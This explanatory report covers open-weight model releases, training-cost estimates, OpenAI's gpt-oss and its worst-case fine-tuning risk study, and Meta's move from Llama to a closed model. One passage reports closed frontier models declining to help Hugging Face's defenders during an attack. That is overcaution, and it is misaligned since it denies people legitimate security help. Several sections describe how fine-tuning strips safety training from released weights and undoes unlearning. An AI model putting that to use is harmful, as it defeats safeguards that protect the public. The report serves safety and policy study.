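# Open-weight release and low-cost training as strategic choices of AI labs

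## What releasing weights means and what training costs

A large language model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are a very large set of numbers it acquires in training. Together they are enough to run the model. A developer has to decide how much to spend on training and, once the model is trained, whether to publish the weights for anyone to download or keep them on its own servers and sell access. AI companies have made very different decisions on both, and several have since changed theirs.

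Publishing a model's weights used to be common. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the practice back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. More companies began withholding weights as they saw how much money they could make by selling access. Of the 96 models RedMonk was tracking in 2026, 51% were open in some way.

### What a holder of the weights can do

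Most software that uses AI reaches it through an API, a paid interface that sends requests to a model on someone else's machines. The company running those machines can log or refuse requests, and can alter or withdraw the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an API or the developer's own applications. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run, though the developer usually doesn't release the training data.

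Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, so a hospital or law firm need not send its files to a third party. The largest models need data-centre hardware, but users can rent it. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but they decide what training to accept and keep the resulting weights.

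Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. A holder can leave out the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the cost and effort of such fine-tuning at close to zero, and cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards on purpose, but they worry about the determined few, who can also study an open model to find attacks that work on similar closed ones. Some users have legitimate reasons to want a model that does not refuse. When attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, closed frontier models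 declined to help the defenders, and according to RedMonk the company turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

Finally, a developer cannot recall weights it has released, because anyone with a copy can keep using it or post it elsewhere. Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub can take a model down, but this stops only casual users. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw once for everybody. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and products built on the old version inherit the flaw. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, whereas a company that turns against openness can apply the new policy only to models it has not yet released.

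Researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released. The most promising approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to bring back. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. They also cite experiments in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards, and they consider the real-world effectiveness of all these methods unproven.

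### Licences and the meaning of open source

Published weights come with a licence. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, sorts these licences into two groups. Permissive licences, chiefly MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions. Some have a revenue gate, which requires companies earning above a set amount to get a separate agreement. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, sets the threshold for its M3 model at $20 million a year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has a revenue gate. Other custom licences require branding, such as a "Built with Llama" label, or forbid listed uses.

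It is doubtful how much these conditions bind anyone. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of them. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights at all, and if it does not, a licence that rests on copyright fails. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A revenue gate probably does restrain a large cloud company, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but a ban on harmful uses does little to stop someone who already intends harm.

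Developers often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for much more. Version 1.0 of its definition for AI starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to supply three things:

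- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The third item is a compromise. A developer must describe all its training data and say where others can get the public or purchasable parts, but it does not have to release data it cannot share. An outsider could build a model close to the original but could not reproduce it exactly.

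An MIT licence on the weights alone does not meet this standard, because it covers only what the developer released. OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) lists Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as failing, and OLMo, from the non-profit institute Ai2, as an example of open-source AI. The boundary is still unclear in some cases. BLOOM, a model from a volunteer research project, is also among the open-source examples, but Bengio and colleagues class it as having use restrictions, which should disqualify it under the first freedom.

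Few notable models are fully open. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* examined 95 notable models from 2025 and found that API access was the most common arrangement, with 45 models, followed by unrestricted open weights. Only four models came with open-source training code, and 80 came with no training code.

### What a training run costs

Outsiders can estimate a model's final-run cost fairly well. This is the part of its total cost that comes from the computing used in the training run that produced the released model. The calculation has three steps.

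> Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
>
> Chip-hours = training operations ÷ (effective operations per second × 3,600)
>
> Final-run cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Parameters here are the weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

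Only a model's active parameters, the weights it uses for each token, count toward its training computation. Many models now use a mixture of experts, an architecture that divides the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. A model with 500 billion weights that uses 50 billion at a time needs about a tenth of the training computation of a model that uses all 500 billion, but it still needs enough memory to hold them all.

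Training a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations. On chips that each achieve 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is 7.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 2.1 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $4.2 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip's effective speed, which is well below its data-sheet speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that developers get 15% to 35% of the theoretical peak of the H800, an Nvidia chip, and pay $1.50 to $3 an hour. Under those assumptions, training the same invented model costs from $3.6 million to $17 million. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model generates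 many attempts at a task and training favours the successful ones. The rule of six also leaves out the computation used to generate those attempts.

Engineers can work on each term in the formula. They can activate fewer parameters, train on fewer but better tokens, keep the chips busier, find cheaper chip hours or do the arithmetic with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed in an 8-bit format at about 1.5 times its peak speed in the usual 16-bit one. At equal utilisation, that would cut the cost of the $4.2 million run to about $2.7 million.

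Frontier runs, which produce the most capable models of their time, are far larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run in its public database. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 170 times as many as the invented example. Epoch AI estimated that the run cost $490 million, both by multiplying chip-hours by a rental price of around $2 an hour and by adding the run's share of the chips' depreciation to the cost of electricity.

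Newer runs have probably cost more, but the evidence is thin. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their models or training datasets, so outsiders lack the inputs to the formula. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's figures up to July 2026, finds that the highest published estimate for a single run had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the cost of final training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. Extrapolating at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, puts the most expensive run of late 2026 at around $1.7 billion, but this figure is not based on any actual model from that period.

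### The rest of the bill

The cost of developing a model includes failed runs, experiments, data, staff and hardware as well as the final training run. In Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies, final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, 12.3% of such spending at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%. If those shares held for the invented model, its $4.2 million run would be part of a total research computing bill of roughly $18 million to $43 million, before salaries. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model covered only the final run, so it is a mistake to compare it with another company's whole research budget.

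Inference (running the finished model to answer requests) is a separate, continuing expense. It takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training. Serving 30 trillion tokens would therefore take the hypothetical model as much computation as training on 10 trillion. A popular model can serve more than that.

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three developers. Its figures for the two Chinese companies come from stock-market filings, while those for Anthropic come from press reports, which are less certain. The figures are in millions of dollars.

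| Company and period | Research computing | Inference computing | Staff | Other | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 (with other) | – | 4,500 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 48 | 86 | 53 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 72 | 48 | 27 |

All three spent more than they earned, and research computing was their largest expense. Spending at the largest labs has since grown. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These are company-wide totals, not the cost of a single model.

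### Two separate choices

Training cost does not determine whether a developer should release a model's weights. A developer can keep a $4 million model behind an API or release the weights of one that cost a hundred times as much. But how much to spend on training and whether to release the weights do affect each other, mainly through who pays.

Once weights are public under a permissive licence, any company with suitable chips can sell access to the model without having paid to develop it. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of inference, which leaves the developer little margin to recover its training costs, although cheaper training leaves less to recover. The developer can instead earn the money elsewhere. RedMonk, which calls open weights a tactic rather than a business model, points to sellers of chips, cloud services and consulting, who gain when more people use models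 of any kind.

Releasing weights also lowers costs for other developers. They can fine-tune a published model for a small fraction of what training one would cost, and if the methods are public too, they can skip experiments that someone else has already paid for. Denain and Wu looked for this effect, reasoning that companies behind the frontier should be able to put more of their computing into final training runs. MiniMax fitted the prediction and Z.ai did not, and a sample of three companies is too small to settle the question. Developers can also get some of the same advantage from closed models through distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs, for example as an API customer, and training another model on them.

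Training cost also affects the safety argument through marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A model may give dangerous advice and still have a marginal risk near zero if equally capable models are already free to download. To measure marginal risk, a developer has to test both the version it plans to publish and what the model can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's assessment, so Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually defensible steps can add up to a large increase in total risk. Cheap training strengthens the case for release on this measure, because withholding a model protects people less when a rival could build its equal for a few million dollars, though the rival would also have to choose to publish it.

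## OpenAI, from withholding GPT-2 to releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led its research, emailed his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on the danger of a sudden jump in AI ability. He argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he reasoned, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

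OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. Some of the founders evidently regarded openness as temporary from the start. But Sutskever proposed no test for when OpenAI should become less open, and the company has since decided what to release one model at a time.

### GPT-2 and the move to an API

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million weights. While watching for abuse, it released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

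In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had expected someone to do this and had described the delay as a way to allow time for discussion.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text barely more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. It offered the staged release as a test case for developers of stronger models. The episode is weak evidence on whether withholding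 was necessary, because one would expect little misuse whether the delay had worked or the model had never been dangerous.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's 175 billion weights private and began selling access to the model through an API in June 2020. It argued that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders had the hardware to run such a large model, and that it could cut off abusive customers but could not take back published weights. Since then, OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety argument have both favoured closed models, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which one decided a given case. With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped disclosing the model's size and training methods, and Sutskever told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share as much as it had. It continued to publish weights for narrower models, such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and Whisper, which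 transcribes speech.

### The return to open weights

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Altman took questions on Reddit. He wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. At the end of March he promised an open-weight reasoning model within months. OpenAI postponed it in June and again in July, when Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests because nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

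On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI launches new open models, rivaling offerings by DeepSeek and Meta*, called them the company's first free, open models since the ChatGPT era began. Both are text-only mixture-of-experts models. The figures below come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
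|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Download size | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Hardware needed | one 80 GB data-centre chip | a computer with 16 GB of memory |
| Training time on Nvidia H100 chips | 2.1 million hours | almost ten times less |

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* explains that the company calls them "open weight" rather than "open source" because it does not publish the training data.

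The 2.1 million chip-hours would cost between $3.2 million and $6.3 million at the $1.50 to $3 per hour that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip. OpenAI reports the hours in its account of pretraining, so they may leave out some of the later reinforcement learning. Altman called gpt-oss "the result of billions of dollars of research" in the announcement quoted by TechRepublic. That amount is compatible with the lower estimate because it refers to years of development, not just the final training run. OpenAI released gpt-oss but kept most of the methods behind it private.

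OpenAI also gave up little revenue by releasing gpt-oss. In OpenAI's own benchmark tests, the larger gpt-oss model beat o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, two of the company's paid models. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was better than both.

Altman's stated reason was to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", and he expected far more good than harm to result. He also tied the release to OpenAI's founding mission. The Star's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025) quotes him describing that mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The Star also reported pressure from American and Chinese competitors. OpenAI made a geopolitical case too, according to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Open Weights and AI for All* (2025),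 a summary of the company's policy statement. OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted the world to build on "American rails". It also said that governments with strict rules on where data may go could run open models on their own machines.

These reasons do not commit OpenAI to opening its best models, and it has not done so. It soon added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models in the same two sizes that, according to Cisco, classify content for safety. As of December 2026, it does not seem to have released or promised a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss, although the evidence is indirect. Every release OpenAI listed on its research page between late September and early November 2026 was a hosted product. In August 2026, it was still using gpt-oss-120b to benchmark its own inference chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading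 speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

OpenAI has kept its strongest models closed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that their models are too capable to open, according to a Business Insider report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026). In the same report, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous for them. OpenAI rates its closed models as far more capable than gpt-oss. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September 2026, it announced that its model Astra had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that with suitable tools Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had judged gpt-oss to be below "High", the level beneath Critical.

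### Testing the worst case

That judgement about gpt-oss came from an unusual study by OpenAI staff, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of open models had mostly tested the version they were about to publish and reported how often it refused dangerous requests. Such tests reveal little about what a determined person could do with the weights, because an attacker can remove the refusals. The team tried to measure that directly by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then testing the results. They wanted to compare the strongest harmful version with models people could already use, and to see how much the fine-tuning would raise its scores.

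OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It compared gpt-oss with three open-weight Chinese models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests.

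The assessment relied mainly on four biology tests. One consists of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. Another requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, the model must find an error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with procedures that experts wrote from their own work and never put online. The model scores below are percentages from a page on *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* at Paper Notes, a site that summarises research. The human baselines are OpenAI's.

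| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long written answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before fine-tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned for biology | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
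| Human experts | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The score of zero reflects refusals, since a version of gpt-oss that did not refuse scored 62.5 on the same questions. On the other tests, the extra training added between 2 and 8 points. All the models wrote better answers than the experts did, but none matched the experts at finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was also well behind o3 on that task. Accounts conflict on which of the two did better on tacit knowledge, though the difference is small enough that it is probably noise. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss finished one point ahead of o3, while the table puts it 1.2 points behind, as does Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

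The hacking results were less worrying. On professional-level contest problems, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, within the error bars, and about three points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole intrusion, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching code offline could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not. In most of its failures, the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up too early. These general weaknesses have little to do with security, and developers are working hard to remove them from every model.

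OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended on two judgements. The first was that the model fell short of High biological capability, which the company's internal policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines as giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3. The second was that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

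Outsiders cannot easily check this. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. The criteria matter because o3 was itself close to the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline in three of four earlier biology tests and missed only on ProtocolQA, so the classification depended heavily on one kind of skill. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

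METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table lists 8. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. The review is good evidence that OpenAI ran its tests competently, but not that it set the right threshold for release.

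Wallace and colleagues also note that their training data were small and incomplete, their software tools were basic, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A better-equipped attacker might therefore get more out of the model. They gave the Chinese models no comparable fine-tuning, so the comparison understates what those models could do and errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it is.

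### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models is an argument from marginal risk, and that risk fell while OpenAI was making the comparison because two other companies released models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had first tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss against R1-0528, then the strongest open model available, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. After SecureBio finished, Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot published Kimi K2. OpenAI ran follow-up comparisons, found the new models competitive in biology, and concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

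The small steps that Bengio and colleagues warn about can add up. Suppose every developer feels free to publish a model that beats the best open one by no more than 3 points on ProtocolQA. Starting from the fine-tuned gpt-oss's score of 28.2%, nine releases could carry open models past the expert baseline of 54% without any of them looking like a significant advance. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

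The reply is that OpenAI did consider it. Its High threshold doesn't depend on what other companies have published, so a series of small steps would still have to stop there. Below that level, the argument goes, withholding a model protects nobody if people can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives them of the privacy, research access and low cost that open weights offer. Society can also strengthen its defences between steps.

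This reply is fairly convincing for gpt-oss. The fine-tuned model was far enough behind both o3 and the experts at laboratory troubleshooting that the absolute test alone could have justified the release. As a general policy, it has two weaknesses. First, a ceiling can stop the series only if developers set it beforehand and all observe it, and OpenAI's is secret. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open. Second, the claim that withholding a model protects nobody is weakest for the leading developer. On TroubleshootingBench, even the original gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin, so OpenAI was raising the baseline in that skill for the next developer. Anthropic avoids the question by not publishing any weights.

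### Safeguards that survive release

A developer that releases a model's weights can try to limit the hazardous knowledge an attacker could get from them. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the text it took from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had helped, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the reduction. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, so the reduction had made no substantial difference.

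Other researchers have had better results from removing dangerous material more thoroughly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents that might bear on biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. In an Anthropic experiment the same year, filtering reduced a model's accuracy above chance by a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results for gpt-oss probably differed because more dangerous material remained in its training data, since even half of a large collection can contain most of its facts.

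Even thorough filtering has limits. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Filtering suits biology, where much of the danger lies in specialised facts. It is unlikely to help as much against hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skill and persistence that no developer wants to remove.

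Methods applied to a finished model have done worse. "Unlearning" is further training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite studies in which it only hid the knowledge, and in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading versions of it. Some researchers have trained models with certain abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the release, but only at small scale. Encryption that would let a model run only with authorisation remains unproven on frontier models.

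gpt-oss-safeguard is suited to serve as a separate filter for an open model. Anyone who has the weights can leave such a filter out, but it can help a company that wants to run the model responsibly and may discourage the least skilled abusers. Watermarks and fingerprints in the weights can sometimes help investigators trace a harmful copy to its source, although a capable attacker can remove them.

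### What the 2026 proposals ask of developers

Because so few protections last, recent proposals place most of the safety work before release. The framework by Tse and colleagues, from the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, covers only open models near the frontier. Under it, developers should estimate before training how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Before release, they should test the most dangerous version an attacker could make, as OpenAI did. The framework also recommends giving auditors full access to the weights and setting a lower threshold for dangerous capability than for a closed model, since the developer will be unable to screen users or monitor what they do.

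The framework has no numerical formula for that level. Developers are to weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings in which it will run against society's capacity to withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, even maliciously modified versions would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish the weights in full.
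- In the yellow zone, the developer should release in stages, give access only to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer an API while it considers publishing the weights.
- In the red zone, where the model crosses a defined limit in a field such as biological threats or cyberattacks, the developer should suspend release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. OpenAI had also staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, but by publishing increasingly large versions, none of which it could withdraw. Z.ai's approach was an improvement because it could stop at any point before publishing the weights.

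Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in open models calls for a different threshold, because small steps can accumulate. Another of their rules could work against this. They base the amount of testing on how far a model is behind the closed frontier, and ask for only light measures when it is well behind. Now that OpenAI's best model has reached Critical in cybersecurity, a model could be well behind it and still be High. The red-zone limits would apply to such a model only if somebody tested it thoroughly enough to discover that it was High.

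Developers often leave the imagined attacker vague, which makes their test results hard to interpret or compare. Zhang asks them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Medical researchers register trial plans in advance for much the same reason, so that they can't change the question to suit the answer. OpenAI did describe its attacker's skill and budget, and clarifying those assumptions was one of METR's urgent recommendations. But OpenAI's description left some routes to harm out of scope. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

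The proposals differ most over the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would have developers release a model openly only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. OpenAI released gpt-oss after looking hard for evidence of severe danger and not finding enough. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would keep every highly capable model closed, and a developer that wants to release one has to decide how much testing without finding danger is enough.

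## Meta, from Llama to Muse

On 30 July 2025, six days before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Meta signalled a move away from open releases. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (reposted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. Until then it had been the most prominent American company giving away large language models. It kept its next major model closed, but by October 2026 it was again publishing weights for models other than its best one.

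### The first Llama models and their licences

Meta announced the first Llama, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down. In June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risks of the release.

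Outsiders soon built on the models. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs Llama on an ordinary laptop, and a group at Stanford spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest version to follow instructions.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let anyone download the weights and use them commercially, with two notable restrictions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. This affected only a handful of very large technology companies. Licensees also could not use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve other large language models. Meta relaxed the rule on outputs in 2024. That year's Llama 3.2 licence grants a royalty-free right to use, modify and redistribute the model, provided that anyone who distributes it displays "Built with Llama".

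### The 2024 case for giving models away

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for giving Llama 3.1 away in an open letter on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released it. Meta reported that training the largest version, with 405 billion weights, took 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, that would cost $46 million to $93 million, about 15 times the equivalent figure for gpt-oss-120b.

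The letter's first business reason was independence. Zuckerberg complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor again for AI. But Meta would have been independent with its own model even if it had never published the weights. His case for openness therefore also depended on the claim that a model keeps up with its rivals only if many outsiders build tools and hardware support around it. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook commercial versions of Unix, and expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. Meta later achieved independence with a closed model, Muse Spark.

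The second reason, that outsiders would improve the tools, has held up better. The engines that run Meta's 2026 open model include llama.cpp and vLLM, both of which began outside the company. The saving is real but smaller than the letter implied. Software that runs one open model can usually be adapted to another, so Meta would have benefited from work on Chinese models even while it published nothing. Faster software also makes a model cheaper to run but not more capable, and Llama fell behind in capability.

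Zuckerberg's third reason was that Meta did not sell access to models, so publishing one would not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. This was not quite true even then, because Meta took a share of the revenue of some companies hosting Llama, as court filings made public in March 2025 showed. In July 2026 it began selling access directly. Advertising still pays for most of what Meta does, so it can afford to give away more than a company that depends on API sales, but publishing a model could now reduce its own sales.

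Fortune (2026) concludes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while its rivals earned more by selling access. This kind of influence lasts only as long as developers prefer the model.

### Llama 4 and the closed Muse Spark

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 to a poor reception. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics alleged its training data had contained the answers to benchmark questions, which Meta denied. Meta had also entered a version tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, where the downloadable version did much worse. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI, hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer, and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

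That July, Zuckerberg said the new group's goal was "personal superintelligence", an AI more capable than people that works for each individual user. He gave safety as the reason for being selective about releases. A year earlier, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". But he had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing models if it came to think that doing so was irresponsible, so the two positions are closer than they look. Still, he made the safety argument just when Meta was spending billions to catch up and had more reason to keep the results to itself. As with OpenAI after GPT-3, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

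The new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld the weights. Outside Meta's own products, only selected partners could use it, through a private API preview. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models (quoted in Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). In May, Wang called Spark unsuitable for open release. Developers who had built on Llama no longer knew whether Meta would publish a successor.

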